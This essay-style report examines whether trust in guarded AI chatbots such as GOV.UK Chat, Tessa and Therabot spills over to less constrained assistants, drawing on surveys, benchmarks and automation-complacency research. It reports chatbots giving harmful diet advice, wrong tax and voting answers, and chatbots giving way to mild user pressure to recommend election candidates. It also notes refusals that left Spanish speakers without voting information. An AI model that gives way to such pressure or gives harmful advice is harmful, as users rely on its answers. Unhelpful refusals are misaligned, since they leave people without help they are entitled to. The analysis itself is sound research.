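In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even though more of them were using it. If good experience with everyday AI raised trust in AI generally, trust might be expected to have risen instead.

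This counts against a strong version of the worry, in which every good experience adds to a general faith in AI that outweighs everything else. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate version. According to Ofcom, the share of adults in Britain using AI tools rose by 23 percentage points in a year. Suppose that starting to use AI raised a person's trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, which would be a large effect. Average trust across all adults would rise by only 2.3 points, because fewer than a quarter of them had started. If bad headlines also lowered everyone's trust by 3 points, average trust would fall by 0.7 points.

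The meaning of the question may have changed too. A person who was asked about "AI" in 2022 might have pictured a film robot or a system that sorts job applications. By 2025 the same person would probably have thought of a chatbot that writes essays and sometimes makes things up. Her rating of "AI" could fall even if her opinion of each system had stayed the same.

Following the same people over several years would be better than comparing users with non-users, because researchers could see whether trust or use changed first. But something else, such as a new job or an enthusiastic friend, could still have increased both, so researchers could establish the cause only by randomly assigning access to a system.

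National averages also can't show whether trust is inflated. AI systems improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025, so a person whose trust stayed level could have gone from trusting them too much to trusting them too little. And a survey about AI in general doesn't show what the teacher thinks of the assistant on her phone, or whether she would check its answer before changing her will.

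## Shared brands and product names

GOV.UK Chat and the general assistant on the retired teacher's phone have different names and logos, so she has to work out how alike they are. A shared name would incline her to assume they were alike before she had thought about it. Marketing researchers have studied this effect for decades, mostly with shops, websites and household goods, and a few recent studies have looked at the labels on AI products.

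### How trust passes from one name to another

In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) use the term "trust transfer" for cases where people base their first judgement of an unknown organisation on its relationship with one they already trust. The trusted source can be a shop, a magazine or a government, not only an AI system.

In their explanation, people first judge whether two organisations belong together, mainly from how much they seem to interact and how similar they seem. If they do seem to belong together, people quickly form an impression of the group and interpret later information to fit it, so someone who trusts one member will tend to trust the others. Longoni and colleagues gave a similar reason why people generalise from one algorithm to another, except that here a link or a logo creates the group.

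Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, tested whether links between websites transfer trust. A link made people more likely to think that the two organisations were alike and did business together, and people who thought so trusted the linked site more. People were also more willing to buy from an online seller when a picture of a building suggested that it had a physical shop.

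In Stewart and Zhang's experiment, people shopped for a laptop using two websites: a computing magazine that most people trusted and a seller they had never heard of. In a pretest with 114 people, a link of any kind made the two firms seem more closely connected, but not more alike. Calling the link a partnership instead of an advertisement made them seem slightly more connected and slightly more alike. People who saw a closer relationship trusted the seller more. However, the researchers could randomly assign only the links, not people's impressions of the relationship, and trusting people may simply see closer relationships. The evidence that seeing a closer relationship increases trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that links make firms seem more connected.

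A brand extension is a new kind of product sold under an established name. Aaker and Keller (1990), in *Consumer Evaluations of Brand Extensions*, found that a good reputation helps a new product most when it seems to fit the old one, for instance because the skills used to make the old product would help make the new one. If so, people would expect a good toothpaste brand to make good mouthwash, but its reputation would do little for a line of shoes.

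People can judge how well a product fits a brand only from what they know about the product, and they may not know how an AI product produces its answers. A chatbot that answers questions about government guidance looks like a natural extension of the government's website because it has the same subject and publisher. But a model writes the chatbot's answers on the spot, while people write and check the website's pages before publishing them. This difference matters more for accuracy than the shared subject does.

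### Experience with branded chatbots

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, changed only the label on a chatbot. They told 403 American adults about a new AI model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. Participants rated their trust in it and then debated a question with it for three rounds. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against each participant's initial position.

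Participants trusted the Chinese model's sincerity and good intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but trusted its competence just as much. The label also made no detectable difference to persuasion. On average, people moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the results ruled out all but a small difference between the two labels.

This fits Everett and colleagues' distinction between trust in a system's performance, which the label didn't affect, and trust in its morals. But neither name had a track record, and the introduction described both models as state of the art, so participants had little reason to think one was more competent. A name that people already associate with good answers might affect trust in performance. The researchers also excluded 40 people who failed a memory check on what they had read, such as the model's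 name or country, whereas outside an experiment some people would pay no attention to the label.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 526 students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot. The chatbot has the university's familiar name and colours, but by default it ran on GPT-4o, as ChatGPT did at the time. The 116 people who regularly used both trusted the university's chatbot more (3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for ChatGPT) and reported noticing fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) from it. They found the two about equally useful, and said they were about equally careful with both.

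The university's chatbot doesn't seem to have been more accurate than ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues asked each system 50 questions based on common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19, but this gap could easily be due to chance. On a much larger test of recognising false answers, the university's chatbot did slightly better (72% right, compared with 70%).

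Some of the extra trust was probably still justified. The university kept people's chats out of model training and allowed access only from its own network. The trust questions covered integrity and good intentions as well as ability, so a person could reasonably report more trust because her data was better protected, even if she didn't expect more accurate answers.

It's also unclear how much the brand mattered. Each extra point of trust in the university went with about 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot and about 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT, and the difference between those figures was not significant. If trust in the university had passed to its chatbot, it should have raised trust in the chatbot more than trust in ChatGPT. Perhaps some people are more trusting in general.

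Other differences could explain the gap too. ChatGPT always showed a warning about mistakes below its text box, while the university's chatbot showed one only on its login page. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study but also used ChatGPT for private purposes, so they may have seen ChatGPT fail at a wider range of tasks. Among people who regularly used only one of the two systems, the university's chatbot had no significant advantage in trust.

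### GOV.UK Chat and the government's reputation

The builders of GOV.UK Chat have described what users believed about it, and their account shows a brand's influence more clearly. More than 11 million people visited GOV.UK each week in 2024, and most British adults have had years to form an opinion of it, but they had no experience of its chatbot when the first pilot began in 2023.

According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the agency invited 1,000 people to try a GOV.UK chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The chatbot's answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and in a few cases it made things up. Some users (the agency didn't give a number) underestimated or dismissed this risk because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

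*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs that came up in the agency's research. Some users thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer would be wrong only if they had made a mistake in asking the question. Some were confident they would spot any errors.

The belief about GOV.UK is a plain case of trust transfer. It's half right, because the source pages may be correct, but the model can still misread them or leave something out. The belief about badly asked questions is more of a problem for learning, because someone who blames herself for every wrong answer counts the chatbot's successes but not its failures, so her trust can only rise. Someone who is sure she would notice an error also has no reason to follow the links and check.

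The designers tried to make the chatbot look less like the GOV.UK website. They tested different logos and found that users took GOV.UK's usual crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. They chose a version with an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". In Aaker and Keller's terms, they were trying to weaken the apparent fit between the two products while keeping the same brand.

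They also rewrote the warnings, because neither a short note on the start page nor a separate page shown before people started had worked well enough. The new introduction appeared inside the chat as a series of messages, timed so that people could read each one before the next arrived. Users then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained hallucination and training data, and warned that the chatbot could sound confident when it was wrong. The messages presented these problems as limits of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't see them as faults of GOV.UK Chat in particular.

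After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could give inaccurate information. That was much higher than in earlier tests, but the researchers had worded the question slightly differently, which may explain some of the improvement. Knowing that errors are possible also doesn't tell people how common they are, and the published result doesn't show whether anyone checked more answers.

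Blaming generative AI in general could raise or lower trust in other systems. The teacher would learn that a general assistant can make things up too, which might make her more careful with it. But she would also learn to see GOV.UK Chat as typical of generative AI. If she then used it for months without noticing a hallucination, she might conclude that hallucinations are rare everywhere. To prevent that, the introduction would also have to say that other products may lack GOV.UK Chat's safeguards against errors.

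The introduction has since become shorter. In March 2026 Sam Dub, the lead product manager, said the app version's three main messages covered the chatbot's purpose and scope, the need to double-check answers, and how the government uses people's conversations. The agency doesn't appear to have published a new figure for how many people understand the risk of errors.

The risk has fallen as accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%, which the Government Digital Service attributes to its data scientists' work and to better models. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. A user who expected 90% of answers to be accurate would have overestimated accuracy by 14 percentage points at the first benchmark, but would be right now. Someone who thinks GOV.UK can't be wrong still has inflated trust,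 because they overestimate the answers' accuracy by 10 points.

Users' opinions changed much less. In the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, but they apparently came from only 45 people, so each could be off by 13 points or more. People also disliked waiting for the newer version's answers. Still, the results give no sign that users noticed how much more accurate the newer version was.

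Most users had little experience of GOV.UK Chat when it officially launched in May 2026. By then the Government Digital Service had counted more than 15,000 questions from some 7,800 people, or about two each. If 90% of answers are accurate, someone who asks two questions has about an 81% chance of both answers being accurate.

Two good answers are weak evidence of a chatbot's accuracy, so a person's trust after seeing them must come mostly from what she believed beforehand. In the Beta-Binomial model, two good answers would raise the expected accuracy from 50% to 67% for someone who starts with no opinion, at Beta(2,2). For someone who starts at Beta(18,2) because she trusts GOV.UK, they would raise it from 90% to 91%. The teacher, who has used the chatbot for months, is probably unusual. Most early users' trust in GOV.UK Chat probably comes mainly from their trust in GOV.UK.

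That trust passed from a website to a chatbot, not from one AI system to another, so it isn't direct evidence that guarded AI inflates trust in less constrained AI. It may even be a reason to worry less. If the teacher credits GOV.UK Chat's good answers to the government instead of the technology, she has no reason to extend that trust to ChatGPT.

The government tells users in *About GOV.UK Chat* that the chatbot shares a model with Claude, so trust in the chatbot might carry over to Claude. Readers might infer that the government vouches for Claude, much as Stewart's participants inferred a business relationship from a link. The same page says that GOV.UK Chat uses only GOV.UK guidance, which is a good reason not to expect identical answers from Claude. Researchers could test the effect by showing the sentence about Claude to a random half of users and then asking all of them how accurate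 they expect Claude to be on tax.

A chatbot could also reduce trust in the website that hosts it. Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, commenting on the agency's post about the redesign, asked why it would use a tool that might undermine credibility it had spent years building. If people see the website and the chatbot as one thing, a bad answer from the chatbot could make them doubt accurate pages.

### Copilot and AI-Pro

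Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several AI products. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's self-regulatory system, decided a case about how Microsoft advertised them. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), the name covered AI features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and Business Chat, which draws on a user's work data and the web.

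Business Chat couldn't do everything the other Copilots could. For example, it couldn't create a document in another Microsoft application, so users had to do some steps by hand to get the result that Copilot would produce inside that application. The division concluded that consumers might not understand such differences, given the context of the claims and Microsoft's use of the name "Copilot" for all the products. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose Business Chat's limits. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations.

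The decision is good evidence that a shared name can leave people unsure what each product does. However, the division was judging what advertisements convey, and didn't measure whether people trusted Business Chat too much or acted on its mistakes. This confusion would also tend to correct itself, because someone who asks Business Chat for a finished presentation soon finds that she has to do part of the work herself. If she had instead assumed that two Copilots were equally accurate, she might never notice that one was getting her sales figures wrong. The consequences could be worse for products that act in the physical world, such as driving systems with names that overstate what they can do.

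The division also objected to Microsoft's advertised claim that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks with Copilot, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10. It said these figures showed how productive people felt, which doesn't establish how productive they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. The feeling may matter more for inflated trust, because people could carry a good impression of one Copilot over to the next whether or not the first had saved them any time.

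A year earlier, the division had reviewed Telecom Business Solutions' use of the OpenAI names "ChatGPT" and "GPT4" to advertise its AI-Pro products, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Telecom Business Solutions Modify its AI-Pro Advertising* (2024). Some of the products did use OpenAI's technology, through OpenAI's developer interface. But the division found that without a clear disclosure, people could reasonably think that AI-Pro was ChatGPT or was affiliated with OpenAI.

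The division accepted the phrases "Powered by OpenAI" and "Powered by ChatGPT Technology" as long as they appeared with a statement that AI-Pro was an independent product not affiliated with OpenAI. The company agreed to comply.

AI-Pro's case resembles a website that links to a better-known one. Stewart and Zhang made two competing predictions about such links. People might extend their trust in the known organisation to the unknown one, regardless of which one made the link. Or they might form a poor first impression of the unknown site and then think less of the known one. A company that advertises with a famous name is presumably counting on the first effect.

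Customers can learn from the accepted wording who made the product and whose technology it uses, but not which safeguards it has. A customer could understand the disclosure and still expect AI-Pro to behave exactly like ChatGPT. Whether that would inflate her trust depends on how well AI-Pro performed, which the division had no need to establish. If its answers were as good as ChatGPT's, a customer who confused the two would still have had accurate expectations of the answers.

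To find out whether a shared name causes overreliance, researchers would have to vary the name and count the mistakes people accept. They could give everyone good experience with one assistant, then switch them to a less accurate assistant with either the same name or a new one. If 40% of people accepted a planted error under the new name and 50% did so under the shared name, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also include correct answers, to show whether the shared name makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more likely to accept any answer.

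## Whether the less constrained system performs worse

If the general assistant answers tax questions as well as GOV.UK Chat does, the retired teacher can trust it just as much without harm. Transferring trust is therefore a problem only if systems with fewer safeguards perform worse, and the evidence that they do is stronger for some kinds of performance than for others.

### General models on government questions

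Majithia and colleagues tested 11 general models for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a research body in London. They used another model, Qwen 2.5, to write questions and expected answers about the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The questions imitated real posts on sites such as Reddit. Seven models answered 7,355 questions, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered a sample of 500. The models seem to have answered from memory, since the researchers left testing with web search to future work.

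Software split each answer into separate claims, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the expected answer supported each one. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. If an answer makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and the expected answer has 10 facts, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9, and the score is 0.82.

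Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Most models' typical scores were higher than their averages, which a minority of very bad answers pulled down. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81. Its median, average and spread are roughly what we would see if six in seven answers were nearly perfect and the rest scored zero. The same reasoning suggests that about one in 20 of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers scored zero.

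The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time, so people would have received the bad answers along with the good ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Another model gave the wrong rules for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

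The scores may be too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained. If each supported claim had matched a different fact, a score of 0.87 would have required expected answers with more than 50 facts each, but they were only about 80 words long. The judge must have accepted many claims that went beyond the expected answer, or counted the same fact several times. However, Majithia and colleagues checked a sample of 100 outputs and found that the automatic scores agreed well with human judgements.

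They also tried something like a simple safeguard by showing each model three examples of good answers. Six models then made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower. Making a model more concise does not seem to make it more accurate. The Open Data Institute recommends keeping answers tightly focused on official sources, as GOV.UK Chat's builders have tried to do.

### GOV.UK Chat on tax questions

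The guarded system also makes mistakes. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the questions that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) put to GOV.UK Chat. LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to complete a tax return, and the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold and explained that other factors might still require a return.

The second answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, and the chatbot said it would not. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value. The third answer was misleading. The chatbot said someone with a pension of £33,000 would not have to repay their winter fuel payment, but the rule depends on total taxable income, and many pensioners have other income.

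The teacher could easily ask a question like the second one, because giving her flat to a relative is an obvious way to try to reduce inheritance tax. GOV.UK Chat won't advise her on whether to do it, but it might wrongly tell her that she would owe no capital gains tax if she did.

One of GOV.UK Chat's safeguards may even make such mistakes more likely. It uses general guidance but not the manuals in which HMRC, the tax authority, sets out the rules in detail. This keeps difficult technical material out of its answers, but it also leaves out some of the exceptions. A general assistant with web search can read the manuals, but it can also use forum posts by people who have misunderstood them.

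### Why the scores can't be compared

GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy and the ODI's average of 0.81 for ChatGPT 5.2 measure different things, so the 9-point gap between them can't be attributed to the safeguards.

| Test | Questions | What counts as right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Apparently from pilot users | The whole answer meets every standard for GOV.UK content | Experts and automated tools |
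| Majithia and colleagues | Written by a model from GOV.UK pages | Each claim matches an expected answer | A small language model |
| LITRG | Common tax questions | A taxpayer would not be misled | Tax specialists |

An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, could score about 0.95 in the ODI's test, but the Government Digital Service would count it as inaccurate if the other two were wrong. However, an answer could lose marks in the ODI's test for a true and useful claim that wasn't in the expected answer. LITRG gave no score, reporting only that GOV.UK Chat was less reliable on LITRG's tax questions than the official figure suggests. It may have chosen questions that are easy to get wrong.

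The Government Digital Service says its own GOV.UK Chat beats consumer assistants on government questions. This is the closest to a direct comparison, but the agency gave no figures to support the claim.

Even a perfect comparison of accuracy would leave out the questions that GOV.UK Chat doesn't answer. On the official figures, it gives about 79 accurate answers and 9 flawed ones to every 100 questions within its scope. If a general assistant answered all 100 and got 85 right, it would give 6 more accurate answers than GOV.UK Chat and 6 more flawed ones. The assistant would be the better choice only if an accurate answer helps more than a flawed one hurts. The Open Data Institute says no advice is better than bad advice on such questions. That seems right for the teacher, who can look up a filing deadline on GOV.UK, but less clear for someone who will otherwise guess.

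### How Tessa lost its script

Tessa, a chatbot for women at risk of eating disorders, is a clearer test because it kept its name after losing a safeguard. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. At first it could send only messages the researchers had written in advance.

That version worked reasonably well. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk either used the chatbot or joined a waiting list. Six months later, worries about weight and shape had fallen about a fifth of a standard deviation more among the women with the chatbot, and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. The chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety.

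A script alone did not make Tessa safe. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one woman answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The designers had written one cheerful reply for every user, so Tessa called it awesome that she could remember feeling confident and offered to help her feel that way more often.

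The team found such mistakes by reading the transcripts every month. They made the replies more neutral and chose between them using software that judges whether a message is positive or negative. (*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this software means Tessa was never truly rule-based.) After many of these changes, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only a few minor errors. This human review was effective and took little time, at most 60 hours over six months.

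In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said it hadn't been told and would not have agreed. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

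The script had probably prevented this kind of harm until it was removed, but an earlier complaint complicates that explanation. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said those words came from the script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written them. Nobody seems to have counted how often either version gave harmful advice, so the case shows that the new version could do harm but not how much more often it did so than the scripted one.

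Tessa also shows how trust can become inflated without anybody being careless. A woman who had used the scripted version or read about the trial had good reason to trust it. In 2023 she would have seen the same name and had no reason to think the trial no longer applied. If NEDA's account is right, the organisation didn't know this either, even though it offered Tessa to the public.

### A generative chatbot under supervision

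Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, writes its own replies using established methods of psychotherapy. Its trial is evidence against concluding from Tessa's failure that a chatbot for vulnerable people should never write its own replies. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped lead the trial, had earlier worked on the scripted Tessa. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list.

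*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on a waiting list. Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* reports that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. Some of those people would presumably have improved without Therabot, so the comparison with the waiting list is a better guide to its effect.

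Therabot and the later version of Tessa both wrote their own replies to people at risk of eating disorders, but only Tessa is known for giving diet tips. Therabot had strong safeguards of another kind. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers monitored its conversations and were ready to step in if anything worrying came up. It's unclear from the trial how much of Therabot's success depended on this monitoring, because everyone who used it was monitored.

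Michael Heinz, the study's first author, warned that no generative AI is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, where it might encounter many kinds of dangerous situations. That includes Therabot as well as general chatbots. The trial is therefore evidence for Therabot with human monitoring. A public version without monitoring would be a less constrained system under the same name, as was the case with Tessa.

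Heinz and his colleagues also wrote that companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that these chatbots do worse than Therabot, which the researchers compared only with a waiting list. A general chatbot might help some people a great deal. For many, the alternative is no treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Jacobson's figure of 1,600 American patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

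Dartmouth reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. If someone loses access to Therabot and transfers that trust to a companion chatbot, they will be trusting a system without Therabot's clinical design or the people who monitored its conversations.

### Election questions with and without safeguards

A dispute about Claude before the November 2026 US midterm elections raised the question of what its safeguards contribute. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on tests commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

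In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one error McQue describes, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so someone who believed it could have lost the chance to vote.

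Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said Claude's website gave comparable answers. If so, the one-in-three figure fairly describes what ordinary users would have got. But the nonprofit made that comparison internally, and "comparable" could still mean a difference of several percentage points.

The safeguards may well have made little difference here. Anthropic told McQue that it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve Claude's replies to people who ask for voting advice. Such instructions can stop a chatbot from recommending a candidate, but it needs a reliable, current source to give the right registration deadline for Michigan. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such source, a feed of voting information that Democracy Works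 compiles with state and local officials. The feed may partly explain why ChatGPT did better than Claude.

Such a source doesn't guarantee good answers either. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses across the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply trusted election information, but ChatGPT still listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

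The two sets of results for Claude are also a reason not to judge a model by its name. A Claude model had the highest average in the ODI's test of British government questions, but Claude had the highest error rate on American voting questions. The versions were probably different, and voting deadlines change more often than most of the rules on GOV.UK. Someone who concluded from the first test that Claude was good at official information would have badly misjudged its performance on the second.

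McQue also tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York. All five (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) refused at first. After two or three prompts, often with the excuse that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to voters with clear liberal or conservative views. OpenAI objected that the test set out to get a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists only matched candidates to the criteria in the prompts. Both points are reasonable, but telling a chatbot that you are in a hurry takes little skill.

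### Where safeguards matter most

The case that less constrained systems perform worse is strongest for refusals. GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into an improper answer, whereas four of the five general chatbots in McQue's test gave way to mild pressure. The two tests used different attempts, so their rates can't be compared. But refusing is easier for a narrow product, because its builders can block everything outside a short list of subjects. A general assistant has to discuss elections without endorsing anyone and diets without encouraging an eating disorder, and there is no simple rule for where to stop.

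Refusals also have drawbacks. According to Gardner, the chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Those figures include technical errors as well as refusals, and they are far above the ODI's rates for models alone. Some of the gap may be deliberate caution about elections, but failing to tell Spanish speakers where to vote doesn't make them safer.

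For crises, the evidence is thinner and mixed. The scripted Tessa relied on keywords to recognise a crisis, and its most common problem was failing to understand messages its designers had not expected. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, it told her to keep recognising her great qualities. A current general model would almost certainly understand her better. But if she were in danger, she might need a person to notice and act, as Therabot's researchers were ready to do, and better language skills would not provide that.

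Accuracy depends more on the model and its sources than on how narrow the product is. A newer model that is wrong 5% of the time, with no safeguards, would make fewer errors than an older one that is wrong 15% of the time, with safeguards that catch half its errors. Government products may well run older models, because testing takes time and response speed matters. The Government Digital Service says that the latest models it tried were more powerful but slower, and that users want faster answers. It has built GOV.UK Chat so that it can change models, which should limit the delay in adopting newer ones.

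A newer model's advantage should be greatest on questions that need reasoning about someone's circumstances, and smallest on facts that change, where an up-to-date official page helps more than a more capable model. The teacher's rent question is mostly about such facts, while her inheritance tax question also needs reasoning. None of these tests covered estate planning by a general assistant, so they don't show whether she should trust one less than GOV.UK Chat, or how much less.

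## How trust reduces checking

Suppose the general assistant is worse at planning for inheritance tax than GOV.UK Chat is at explaining rental income. The retired teacher could overrate the assistant without harm if she checked its answers and caught the mistakes. But she stopped following GOV.UK Chat's links after a few good answers, and she may not check the assistant's answers either. Most experiments on this loss of vigilance follow people who stay with one system, so they are better evidence about how trust affects checking than about whether trust gained with one system reduces checking of another.

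### Two ways to miss a mistake

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by giving her sister a house because a chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the system left it out, as the teacher did with GOV.UK Chat's answer about rental income. Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

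Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it seems to be working. It causes no harm while the system keeps getting things right, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people seldom intend to overrely on AI, and that they rely on it to save time and effort, not only because they trust it. Someone in a hurry may therefore skip a check they know they should make.

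### How a run of good answers ends the checking

Checking takes effort, so it makes sense to check less when there are fewer mistakes to find. Suppose a check costs the teacher £4 worth of her time and catches 80% of errors, and an error she doesn't catch costs her £100. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves her £4 on average (5% of 80% of £100), which is what it costs. So she should check only if she thinks the error rate is above 5%.

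In the Beta-Binomial model, someone who starts at Beta(8,2) expects 20% of answers to be wrong. Each good answer lowers that figure, and after 30 in a row it reaches 2/40, or 5%. After one more good answer, checking no longer seems worth the time. That judgement would be right for a well-guarded system. If safeguards keep errors down to 1.5%, a check saves only £1.20 on average, less than the time it takes is worth.

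The same habit is expensive with a system that is wrong 15% of the time, where a check would save £12, and it is hard to break. Suppose the teacher notices only one error in ten when she doesn't check. The system will then seem to be wrong 1.5% of the time, as if it had good safeguards. If she counts every answer she didn't question as a success, her trust will keep rising. If she realises that unchecked answers prove little, her trust will stay the same, but it is already too high for her to start checking again.

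Someone who checked every answer from the same system would find errors in 12% of them and have good reason to keep checking. So after years of using the system, someone who always checked and someone who never did could both think their experience supported their habit.

Whether a person makes a habit of checking answers depends on how much she trusts the system at the start, so trust spillover could do lasting damage. A person who expects 10% of answers to be wrong, with a Beta(18,2) prior, would stop checking only after about 20 clean checks in a row, which has about an 8% chance of happening. A person who expects 4% of answers to be wrong would never start checking. Occasional checks would correct her expectation, but only slowly. If she checked one answer in ten, she would need about 83 answers, on average, to catch her first error.

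Higher stakes don't necessarily lead her to check, because the checks cost more too. If a solicitor charges £400 to review an inheritance tax plan, and a mistake would cost £10,000, the review is worth paying for only if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 5%, the same threshold as before.

### Automation that never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, and also watched for malfunctions that an automated system failed to detect. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

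After about 20 minutes with the automation, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. This fits the account above, because changes in reliability give people repeated reasons to check.

However, some of the constant systems performed poorly. If good performance were the only reason people stopped watching, those with a consistently poor system should have stayed alert. Predictability may also reduce vigilance, as trust does, because people who think they know how a system behaves see little point in watching it.

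Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the system was their only task, whether or not its reliability changed. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention. Drivers of self-steering cars are closer to this situation than the teacher is. She has only one answer to check and isn't flying an aircraft at the same time, so the experiment may exaggerate how quickly she would stop noticing errors. But she still has other things she could do that afternoon instead of checking.

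### Measuring how people use right and wrong advice

Simply counting how often people follow an AI system doesn't show whether they rely on it too much, because following good advice is sensible. Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer and then let them change their own. Researchers can calculate two measures from the cases where the two answers differ:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
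- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 questions right on her own, an AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8. Only the AI is right on 32, and only she is right on 12. If she switches to the AI's answer on 75% of the 32 (24) and keeps her own on 50% of the 12 (6), she ends with 48 + 24 + 6 = 78 right answers.

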